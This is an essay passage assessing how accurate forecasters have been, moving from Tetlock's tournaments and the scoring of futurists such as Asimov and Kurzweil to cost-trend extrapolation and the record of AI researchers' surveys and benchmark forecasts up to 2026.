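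Tetlock's study probably understates how well people can forecast. The experts had nothing to win, and he had to promise them anonymity. Results were much better in a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how Tetlock and Mellers's team won by training forecasters, having them work together and combining their forecasts statistically. The team's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. Each year the team picked out the top 2% of its forecasters, the original superforecasters. They did just as well the following year, which they would not have done if they had merely been lucky.

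This success doesn't extend to long-range forecasts. Dan Luu, who has graded many futurists, quotes Tetlock's later conclusion that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses.

Luu suggests that technology may be easier to forecast than politics. The conditions for the Arab Spring had existed for years before coincidences that nobody could have foreseen set it off. Someone in 1980 could predict that computers would keep getting smaller and faster just by assuming that an existing trend would continue. Engineers also keep most of what they learn, so technology seldom regresses as governments can. If simple extrapolation could beat experts even in politics, it should do better still in technology, where trends are steadier.

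### Checking old forecasts of technology

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. R. E. Albright assessed its technology forecasts in 2002 and found about 45% of them accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but less than about half were in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

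The same record looks much worse when the forecasts are scored as probabilities. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95% confident in their forecasts. Someone who says 90% and is right 45% of the time has a Brier score of 0.45, where lower is better. Saying 45% each time would have scored about 0.25. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, replies that overconfident forecasters can still have something useful to say. A reader who had cut Kahn and Wiener's confidence in half would have learned something from their book.

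Fye and colleagues obtained a much lower figure in 2013. According to Kott and Perconti, each forecast in that study named the year in which something would happen, and it counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. A five-year forecast could therefore miss by a year and a half, and a twenty-year forecast by six years. About 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of forecasts for eleven years or more did, despite their wider margins.

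The forecasts in Kott and Perconti's own study were far more accurate. They collected 81 forecasts of the military technology that would exist in 2020, from five sources written in the 1990s. The sources included a report for a defence think tank and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if a technologically developed country had tested a complete system, or if someone was selling it or using it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

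As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to forecast. The 38 forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts of weapons for use against visible targets averaged only 0.50. They included two conflicting predictions, that no laser weapons would be available on ground or air platforms and that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft.

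Most of the gap between 14% and 0.76 may come from how success is defined. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a device would exist in 2020, and a company began selling it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as fully correct. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the device arrived more than seven and a half years before 2020. It is much easier to predict correctly that a technology will exist by 2020 than that it will arrive around 2020, because technologies rarely disappear once they have arrived.

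Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess, which may have raised the overall score by removing some of the worst forecasts. But they also deleted caveats, which counted against forecasters who had written that something was possible if research went well. They give an even higher figure, 89%, for forecasts that pointed towards promising and active research. That is a weak test, since forecasts of fusion power would have passed it for decades. Both men held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

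They admit that they left a larger gap by checking only whether the predicted technologies appeared, not whether the forecasters had missed others. Even if every forecast on a list were right, an army using it could still face a weapon that the list left out.

### Scoring famous futurists

In 2022 Karnofsky commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so nobody could say he had picked them for their accuracy. Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction and extracted every prediction it could find. Most predictions had no date, and for these Arb generally assumed the writer's average time horizon. Karnofsky reported the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

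The hit rate depends on what happens to the ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky leaves them out:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the unclear cases | Counting them as wrong | Counting them as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

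How unclear cases are scored matters even more for smaller groups of predictions. On predictions purely about what technology could do, Asimov was right 73% of the time if unclear cases are excluded and 48% if they count as wrong.

A hit rate also means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. In 1964 Asimov made the impressive prediction that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens, but he also predicted that cars would travel a foot or two above the ground. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions that nobody would invent things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. Heinlein got only one right of the 17 predictions that Arb rated as difficult and could clearly score. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. His record shows good judgement about which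 claims to challenge, but someone using his method would almost never predict a major change before it was nearly certain.

Karnofsky concludes that the three writers' record was "fine", given how little effort they seem to have put into their predictions. Luu, who started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, was much harsher. Among those who had made enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

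The results differ partly because Luu and Arb assessed different people. Wikipedia's list contains people who became famous for bold predictions, and even by a stricter count Luu finds that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did significantly better than the people on that list. But Luu also grades differently, counting a near miss as a miss and excluding statements that something "may well" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong. Luu also excludes predictions that an existing trend will become somewhat more important. Arb had marked some predictions of both these kinds as clearly right, so excluding them removes many easy successes.

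Graders have scored Kurzweil's predictions very differently. Peter Diamandis, an admirer, counted 127 of 147 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and found 4 right out of 59. Karnofsky relied on volunteers' ratings of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The volunteers rated about as many of the predictions about 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among the predictions about 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. When Luu averaged the volunteers' ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019, only three came out as plainly "true".

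Even careful graders using the same rules disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score ten of Asimov's predictions using Arb's system. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven and was generally harsher.

Luu's strict reading is right for someone who wants to know whether to rely on a forecast as written, but it is too strict for judging whether a forecaster can help with planning. A thirty-year prediction that came true two years late would still have been a useful warning. However, a generous grader can keep rounding up until the record supports a favoured conclusion. Luu accuses Karnofsky, who wanted to show that forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention, of doing this. To its credit, Arb published its scores and offered five dollars for each one that a critic persuaded it to change.

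Luu thinks good forecasters know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes. Luu's examples include Microsoft executives of the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine specific predictions right. These examples seem to conflict with Tetlock's finding that expertise added little to accuracy. But Luu picked these people from memory because they had been right, and admits that this could bias the comparison. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer also knew the industry well, but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

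### Extrapolating costs

Graders argue less when the forecast is a number, such as the price of a solar panel. Researchers have therefore tested two simple rules on decades of cost data. *Moore's law*, in its general form, is that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year. *Wright's law* is that it falls by a steady percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

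In 2013 Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law with several rivals. An abstract in *Technological Parasitism* (2019) reports that Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's, while Farmer and Lafond (2015) describe the result as roughly a tie in *How predictable is technological progress?*. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again does only slightly better, and the two laws' forecast errors are usually similar in size and direction.

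Wright's law and Moore's law agree so closely because output often grows at a steady rate. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years, then under Wright's law the cost falls by about 10.6% a year. Moore's law fitted to the same history gives the same rate. Their forecasts would differ only if production growth changed, for instance because a government began to subsidise the technology.

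Farmer and Lafond tested how far ahead such trends remain useful, using cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, beer and solar panels. They made 6,391 forecasts as if from past dates, each based on the trend in the previous six years of data, and compared them with actual costs up to 20 years later.

They assume that the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount each year, plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. (On a log scale, equal steps are equal percentage changes.) A forecaster estimates the average from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *h* years ahead. The shocks of those *h* years accumulate, and if they are independent, their variances add up to *hK*². The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so after *h* years it is *h* times as large, and its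 variance is *h*² times as large. The total is:

error variance = *K*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

If the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same data, Farmer and Lafond multiply this by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) to allow for the extra uncertainty.

When they checked the basic formula against the data, it had the right shape but understated the squared errors by about half. They got a good match by assuming that shocks tend to persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress often leads into another. With *K* = 0.1 and ten yearly changes to learn from, the two versions give these errors:

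| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the misjudged trend | Typical error if shocks are independent | Typical error if shocks persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.8 |

The variances are for independent shocks, and a "typical error" is one standard deviation. A factor of 2.2 means the true cost will lie between the forecast divided by 2.2 and the forecast multiplied by 2.2 about two times in three. At ten years, when the horizon equals the length of the record, both sources of error are the same size. Beyond that, the error from misjudging the trend is larger, and only a longer record can reduce it.

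A forecast with an error of this size is still useful. A technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year should become roughly seven times cheaper in 20 years. The likely range, allowing for persistent shocks, is 2.6 to 21 times cheaper. That range is too wide to set a price from, but an investor could be fairly sure that the price will be much lower.

Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond found an average yearly change in log cost of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24. A forecaster with ten years of data would have expected transistors to become about 150 times cheaper over the next decade, with a typical error of a factor of 4. The forecaster could have been even more certain than with the slower technology that costs would fall, but much less certain about how far.

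These figures make forecasting look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, that showed no clear improvement over the whole record. Someone forecasting partway through that period could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also seems to have been slightly slower than the trend predicted at horizons beyond eleven years.

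Farmer and Lafond's main warning about expert judgement is nuclear power. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. One error of that size over 20 years would not be surprising, but errors in the same direction for decades suggest bias. Experts can share the same information, copy one another or have a stake in the technology. Extrapolating from past costs avoids some of these problems and allows forecasters to check how large past errors were. Farmer and Lafond used this method to estimate a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow by comparison, although that cost includes more than the panels. Farmer and Lafond still recommend combining extrapolation with expert judgement.

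### Which forecasts have been reliable

Forecasts that a measured trend will continue have the best record, especially when the trend has lasted at least as long as the forecast period. But the forecaster has to measure the trend first. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year per year within a decade. According to Luu, the gain was then about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. Extending those figures would have produced a much more accurate forecast.

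Specialists can sometimes see that a trend is about to end. Around 2000, semiconductor engineers widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in computer speed. Luu recalls that undergraduates learned this in class while futurists were still predicting that the gains would accelerate. This is a good reason to ask experts what drives a trend, even if a simple rule can extrapolate it equally well.

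A forecaster can also predict a trend correctly but misjudge how people will respond to it. Dixon was roughly right about how far the cost of telephone lines would fall, and he concluded that households would have many of them. He also expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did, but didn't foresee that they would make the extra lines unnecessary.

Information technology has been easier to forecast than physical technology, in forecasts for both 2000 and 2020, which is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI. But those successes were mostly about whether something would exist by a given date, and forecasts of when something will happen have done much worse. Under the rule Fye and colleagues used, a 2026 forecast that AGI will arrive in 2046 would count as correct if AGI arrived anytime from 2040 to 2052. Only about one in seven of the long-range forecasts they checked came that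 close.

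## Predictions by AI researchers from the 1950s to the surveys of the 2020s

AI researchers began giving dates for human-level machines soon after they founded the field in the 1950s. Several of the most famous dates were much too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, includes these five:

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
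| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a person can within twenty years | 1985 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | About 1997 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1970: a machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec, 1988: computers will have humanlike abilities by around 2010 | 2010 | Did not happen |

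Minsky later said that his 1970 remark was misquoted. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would become chess champion, but it took 39 years instead of ten. Moravec, a roboticist, made a mistake that is more relevant today. He correctly expected computing power to keep growing exponentially, but he assumed that humanlike abilities would come with it. People make a similar assumption when they use METR's time horizons to predict when research will be automated.

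A list of failures can't show how often experts are wrong, and some of the Archive's verdicts are harsh. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Archive marks this as false because the number of American radiologists has grown, but that is evidence about employment rather than about whether people or machines read scans better.

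Simon and Minsky were also bolder than many of their colleagues, so their predictions are weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results. The median answer was 50 years, or about 2022, and the largest group chose more than 50 years.

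Other people were just as confident about what machines would not do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. After that match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. Experts still make this kind of mistake. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050, and the proof came a month later.

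### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. The experts also contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked much like those that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for human-level AI. News outlets such as BreezyScroll have reported this as a finding that experts were no more accurate than the public, which goes too far because human-level AI had not arrived and many of the predicted dates were still in the future. The similarity is still awkward for the experts, since people with special knowledge of a subject would normally give different answers from people without it.

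In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that "a few decades" is a popular answer because a date 30 years away is near enough to interest an audience but too far away for anyone to ask which current research will get there, and because the forecaster will probably have retired by then. Alexander calls the habit of always answering "about 30 years" Platt's Law, after the writer Charles Platt.

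People who volunteer a prediction may have unusual views. A survey can reduce this problem by asking everyone in a defined group, although some will not reply.

### Who answered the surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied (31%). The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

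The sample leaned towards people with a special interest in the subject. Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the replies, and 65% of those invited took part, compared with only 10% of the Greek AI association's members. Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050. The choice of average affected the result even more than the choice of group. Across all respondents, the mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few people gave extremely late dates.

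Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016 her team asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption by firms. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports those of the next two surveys.

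| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace's threshold is higher than Müller and Bostrom's because it covers every task, not just most professions. That may explain why her respondents gave later dates in 2016 than theirs had three years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do almost every human task by 2060. Grace surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, and the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

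The dates in the table, often called medians, may not match any single respondent's answer. Each person supplied three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. Grace's team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging require judgement calls.

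Critics have worried that people alarmed about AI were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that her invitations did not mention risk, that she paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. She did find that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often, and this group expects human-level AI sooner. A representative sample might therefore have given slightly earlier dates, but the wording of the questions had a much larger effect.

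### The same question in different words

Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The predicted date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In Grace's surveys of AI researchers, it was later by 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

Different people answered the two questions, so few can have contradicted themselves outright. But Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. Before giving a date, the group asked about all occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. This may have made them think of obstacles that the other group overlooked. If so, their later date is the more considered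 one, though a very difficult example can also make people's estimates too late.

A smaller gap appeared when Grace's team changed only the form of the answer. They gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a year and asked for a probability. In 2023, people who had to name a year put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who had to name a probability put it 34 years away. In 2016, the median respondent who had to name a year put the 50% point 40 years away, but the median respondent who had to give the chance within 40 years said 30%.

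The effect varies by task. Among ten of the narrower 2016 tasks, asking for a probability gave a later date for five, an earlier date for two and the same date for three.

Alexander compares this to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". People with firm opinions would have given the same answer to either wording, but those without decided on the spot and were influenced by the choice of word. Many AI researchers may likewise have no settled date in mind. In 2023, only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

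AI researchers' answers as a group are still fairly repeatable. When Grace's team added four publication venues in 2023, the new respondents held similar views to those from the original two. Horowitz also found that researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 agreed with the 2016 group. A typical AI researcher will therefore give a predictable answer to a particular question, but the answer can change with the wording, so it doesn't necessarily express a stable belief about the world.

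Someone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date has therefore chosen the question about tasks over the one about occupations, which gave 2116. Another question in the 2023 survey lends some support to the earlier date. Grace's team asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. But the projection relies on another guess by the same people, and the last steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

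### Grading the milestones of 2016

In 2016, Grace's team also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a history essay for school. Many of the dates the researchers predicted have passed.

Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, using the year by which respondents had given each milestone a 50% chance. AI had reached six milestones earlier than expected, and six others were late or overdue. Only one result fell outside the range that respondents were 90% sure of. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, though respondents had been confident that it would. He was especially impressed that they had predicted AI would be able to write school essays in 2023, since he judged that it could do so that year.

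That success also depends on how the question was worded. Alexander used the answers from people who were asked to name a year. Grace and colleagues combined those with answers to the other form of the question, and their published date for essays was 2026.

As a group, the respondents had the overall pace about right. They had expected AI to reach about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when another grader judged that it had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

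The respondents were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the proportion that happened, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the respondents. This is a demanding comparison because nobody knew that proportion in 2016, but it means that nearly all of the measured skill could have come from knowing roughly how many milestones AI would reach. However, randomly swapping the respondents' forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31 in one trial, which suggests that they knew something about the order.

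Small disagreements about the outcomes can change these conclusions:

- *StarCraft.* DeepMind's program beat 99.8% of human players at this strategy game but not the very best. The grader at first counted the milestone as reached, then changed the verdict after readers objected. That and a similar change to the milestone about explaining moves in a game worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21.
- *School essays.* The grader found no ChatGPT essay that had earned high marks by the cut-off date, and a teacher had given two of them less than half marks. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then wrote better ones. Counting those would have worsened the score to 0.24.
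- *Sorting lists.* Respondents had to imagine a neural network learning to sort from examples. Graders disagreed about whether a different kind of program counted.
- *Transcription.* Alexander marks this as achieved in one of his tables and as not achieved in another.

A single essay matters so much because the grader rounded forecasts down for dates between the points that respondents gave. Respondents saw a 10% chance of good essays after two years and a 50% chance after seven. The grader checked the result after about five and a half years and used 10%. That forecast scores 0.81 if AI could write the essays and 0.01 if it couldn't. Spread over 32 milestones, the difference of 0.80 changes the average by 0.025. A straight line between the two points would have given a forecast of 38%, and the verdict would have changed the average by less than 0.01. The rounding made the respondents look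 worse than they were, so their true score was probably better than 0.21, though it is hard to know by how much.

The definition of a milestone also makes forecasts harder to grade. Grace's team counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try. Angry Birds may well have been feasible by 2023, but no laboratory seems to have tried seriously. Graders who look only for published results will therefore tend to underestimate how quickly tasks became feasible.

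### Did respondents learn, or did the date recede?

In 2022 Grace asked the same questions again, mostly of different researchers. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the respondents expected and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

AI had already met some of the nine milestones before the survey began. Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, but the 2022 respondents expected it to be met in 2027. They may reasonably have assumed that a question about the future excluded things AI could already do. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed, which they had put between four and ten years away.

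Alexander's explanation is that respondents judged how hard a task seemed and turned that into a number of years, rather than predicting a particular date. If "hard but not impossible" always becomes "about six years", a researcher asked in 2016 will say 2022, and one asked in 2022 will say 2028. If AI first manages the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although both researchers used the same rule. If Alexander is right, the good score for 2016 was partly luck.

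He tested this by comparing the two surveys, which were six years apart. If respondents always placed milestones the same number of years away, the predicted dates would have moved six years later, and if they kept to their original dates, there would have been no change. The median milestone's date moved three years later, halfway between the two. Some of that delay could be a reasonable response to slow progress, since AI still hadn't folded laundry well by the date they first gave. But slow progress can't explain why the predicted date for poker moved eight years later after AI had already won.

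The forecasts for human-level AI followed a different pattern. In 2016, respondents put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 45 years away. If that wait had stayed the same, the date would have been 2067 in the 2022 survey and 2068 in the 2023 survey, but it was 2060 and then 2047. The questions were almost identical, and even the respondents who had to name a probability in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined figure for 2022. Platt's Law doesn't describe these forecasts, because the expected wait got shorter.

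The timing suggests that respondents were reacting to ChatGPT and the rapid progress that followed it. If so, they were learning from evidence, but late and all at once. Language models had been improving for years before the 2022 survey, yet the date moved by only one year in that time. Changes in the date for automating every occupation are even harder to explain as learning. That date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Nothing in AI research between 2016 and 2022 was discouraging enough to justify the first change.

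In 2016, survey respondents gave 2066 as the date when AI would prove new mathematical theorems worthy of the top journals. By 2022, they had brought that date forward by 29 years, to 2037. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, each solving a well-known and important open problem. The 2016 forecast was at least 40 years too late, and the 2022 forecast was at least 11 years too late, even though it was for only 15 years ahead.

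## How forecasts made since 2022 compare with what happened

Most of the dates in the large surveys of AI researchers are still far off. But since 2022, forecasters have also answered many questions about AI whose answers would be known within a few years, and enough of those answers are now known to check the forecasts. Most forecasters underestimated progress on test scores and mathematics. They erred in both directions on AI's wider effects.

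### Test scores

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. Events have now settled 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that came about:

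| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are treated as four yes/no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, where lower is better. Answering 50% each time would score 0.25.

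Those scores are very poor, but they may reflect a single mistake. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who expected slow improvement was likely to get all of them wrong. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in either group did not beat simple rules such as assuming no change.

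The experts' lead on AI doesn't necessarily mean that they understood it better, because they predicted more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

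In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. Some of these forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

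The panel's forecast did miss, but less dramatically than "five years in a few weeks" suggests. A reader of the Institute's newsletter pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. A model that solves five of 15 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The panel's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 differed by about three problems.

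The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon suggests where some of these errors come from. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

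The experts' forecast for 2026 implied growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, or a doubling about every seven months. That was the rate METR first reported in 2025, but by early 2026 its data showed much faster growth. The experts were even more cautious about the eight-hour milestone. The median expert expected it in 2030, though doubling every seven months would put it in autumn 2027.

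Todd describes a milder form of the same mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last or return to the older trend, so he often chose a figure halfway between them. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but these forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

Forecasters did much better in a survey run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results:

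| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

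The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed too low, and those who answered afterward guessed somewhat too high, so the combined median fell between the two groups' guesses.

Many respondents expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores, which would attract scrutiny, so they forecast a lower published score on Cybench. The companies published high scores anyway, so this reasoning seems to have made the forecasts less accurate.

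The AI Digest's respondents expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than people who expected them later, so short timelines may not explain the group's accuracy. The respondents had other advantages over the tournament's forecasters, including a horizon of one year instead of three and a chance to see recent models.

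The AI Digest's respondents also had a fairly good sense of their own uncertainty. They could add ranges that they were 80% sure of, and about 77% of those ranges contained the right answer. However, only about a third of respondents gave a usable range on any question, and those who did may be more careful than most. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, found much worse calibration among his readers. He asked for ranges that they were 90% sure of, but on a question about competitive programming their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half will be wrong whatever happens.

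### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems announced in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

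The expert panel's forecast was closer to what happened, partly because the panel answered an easier question. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

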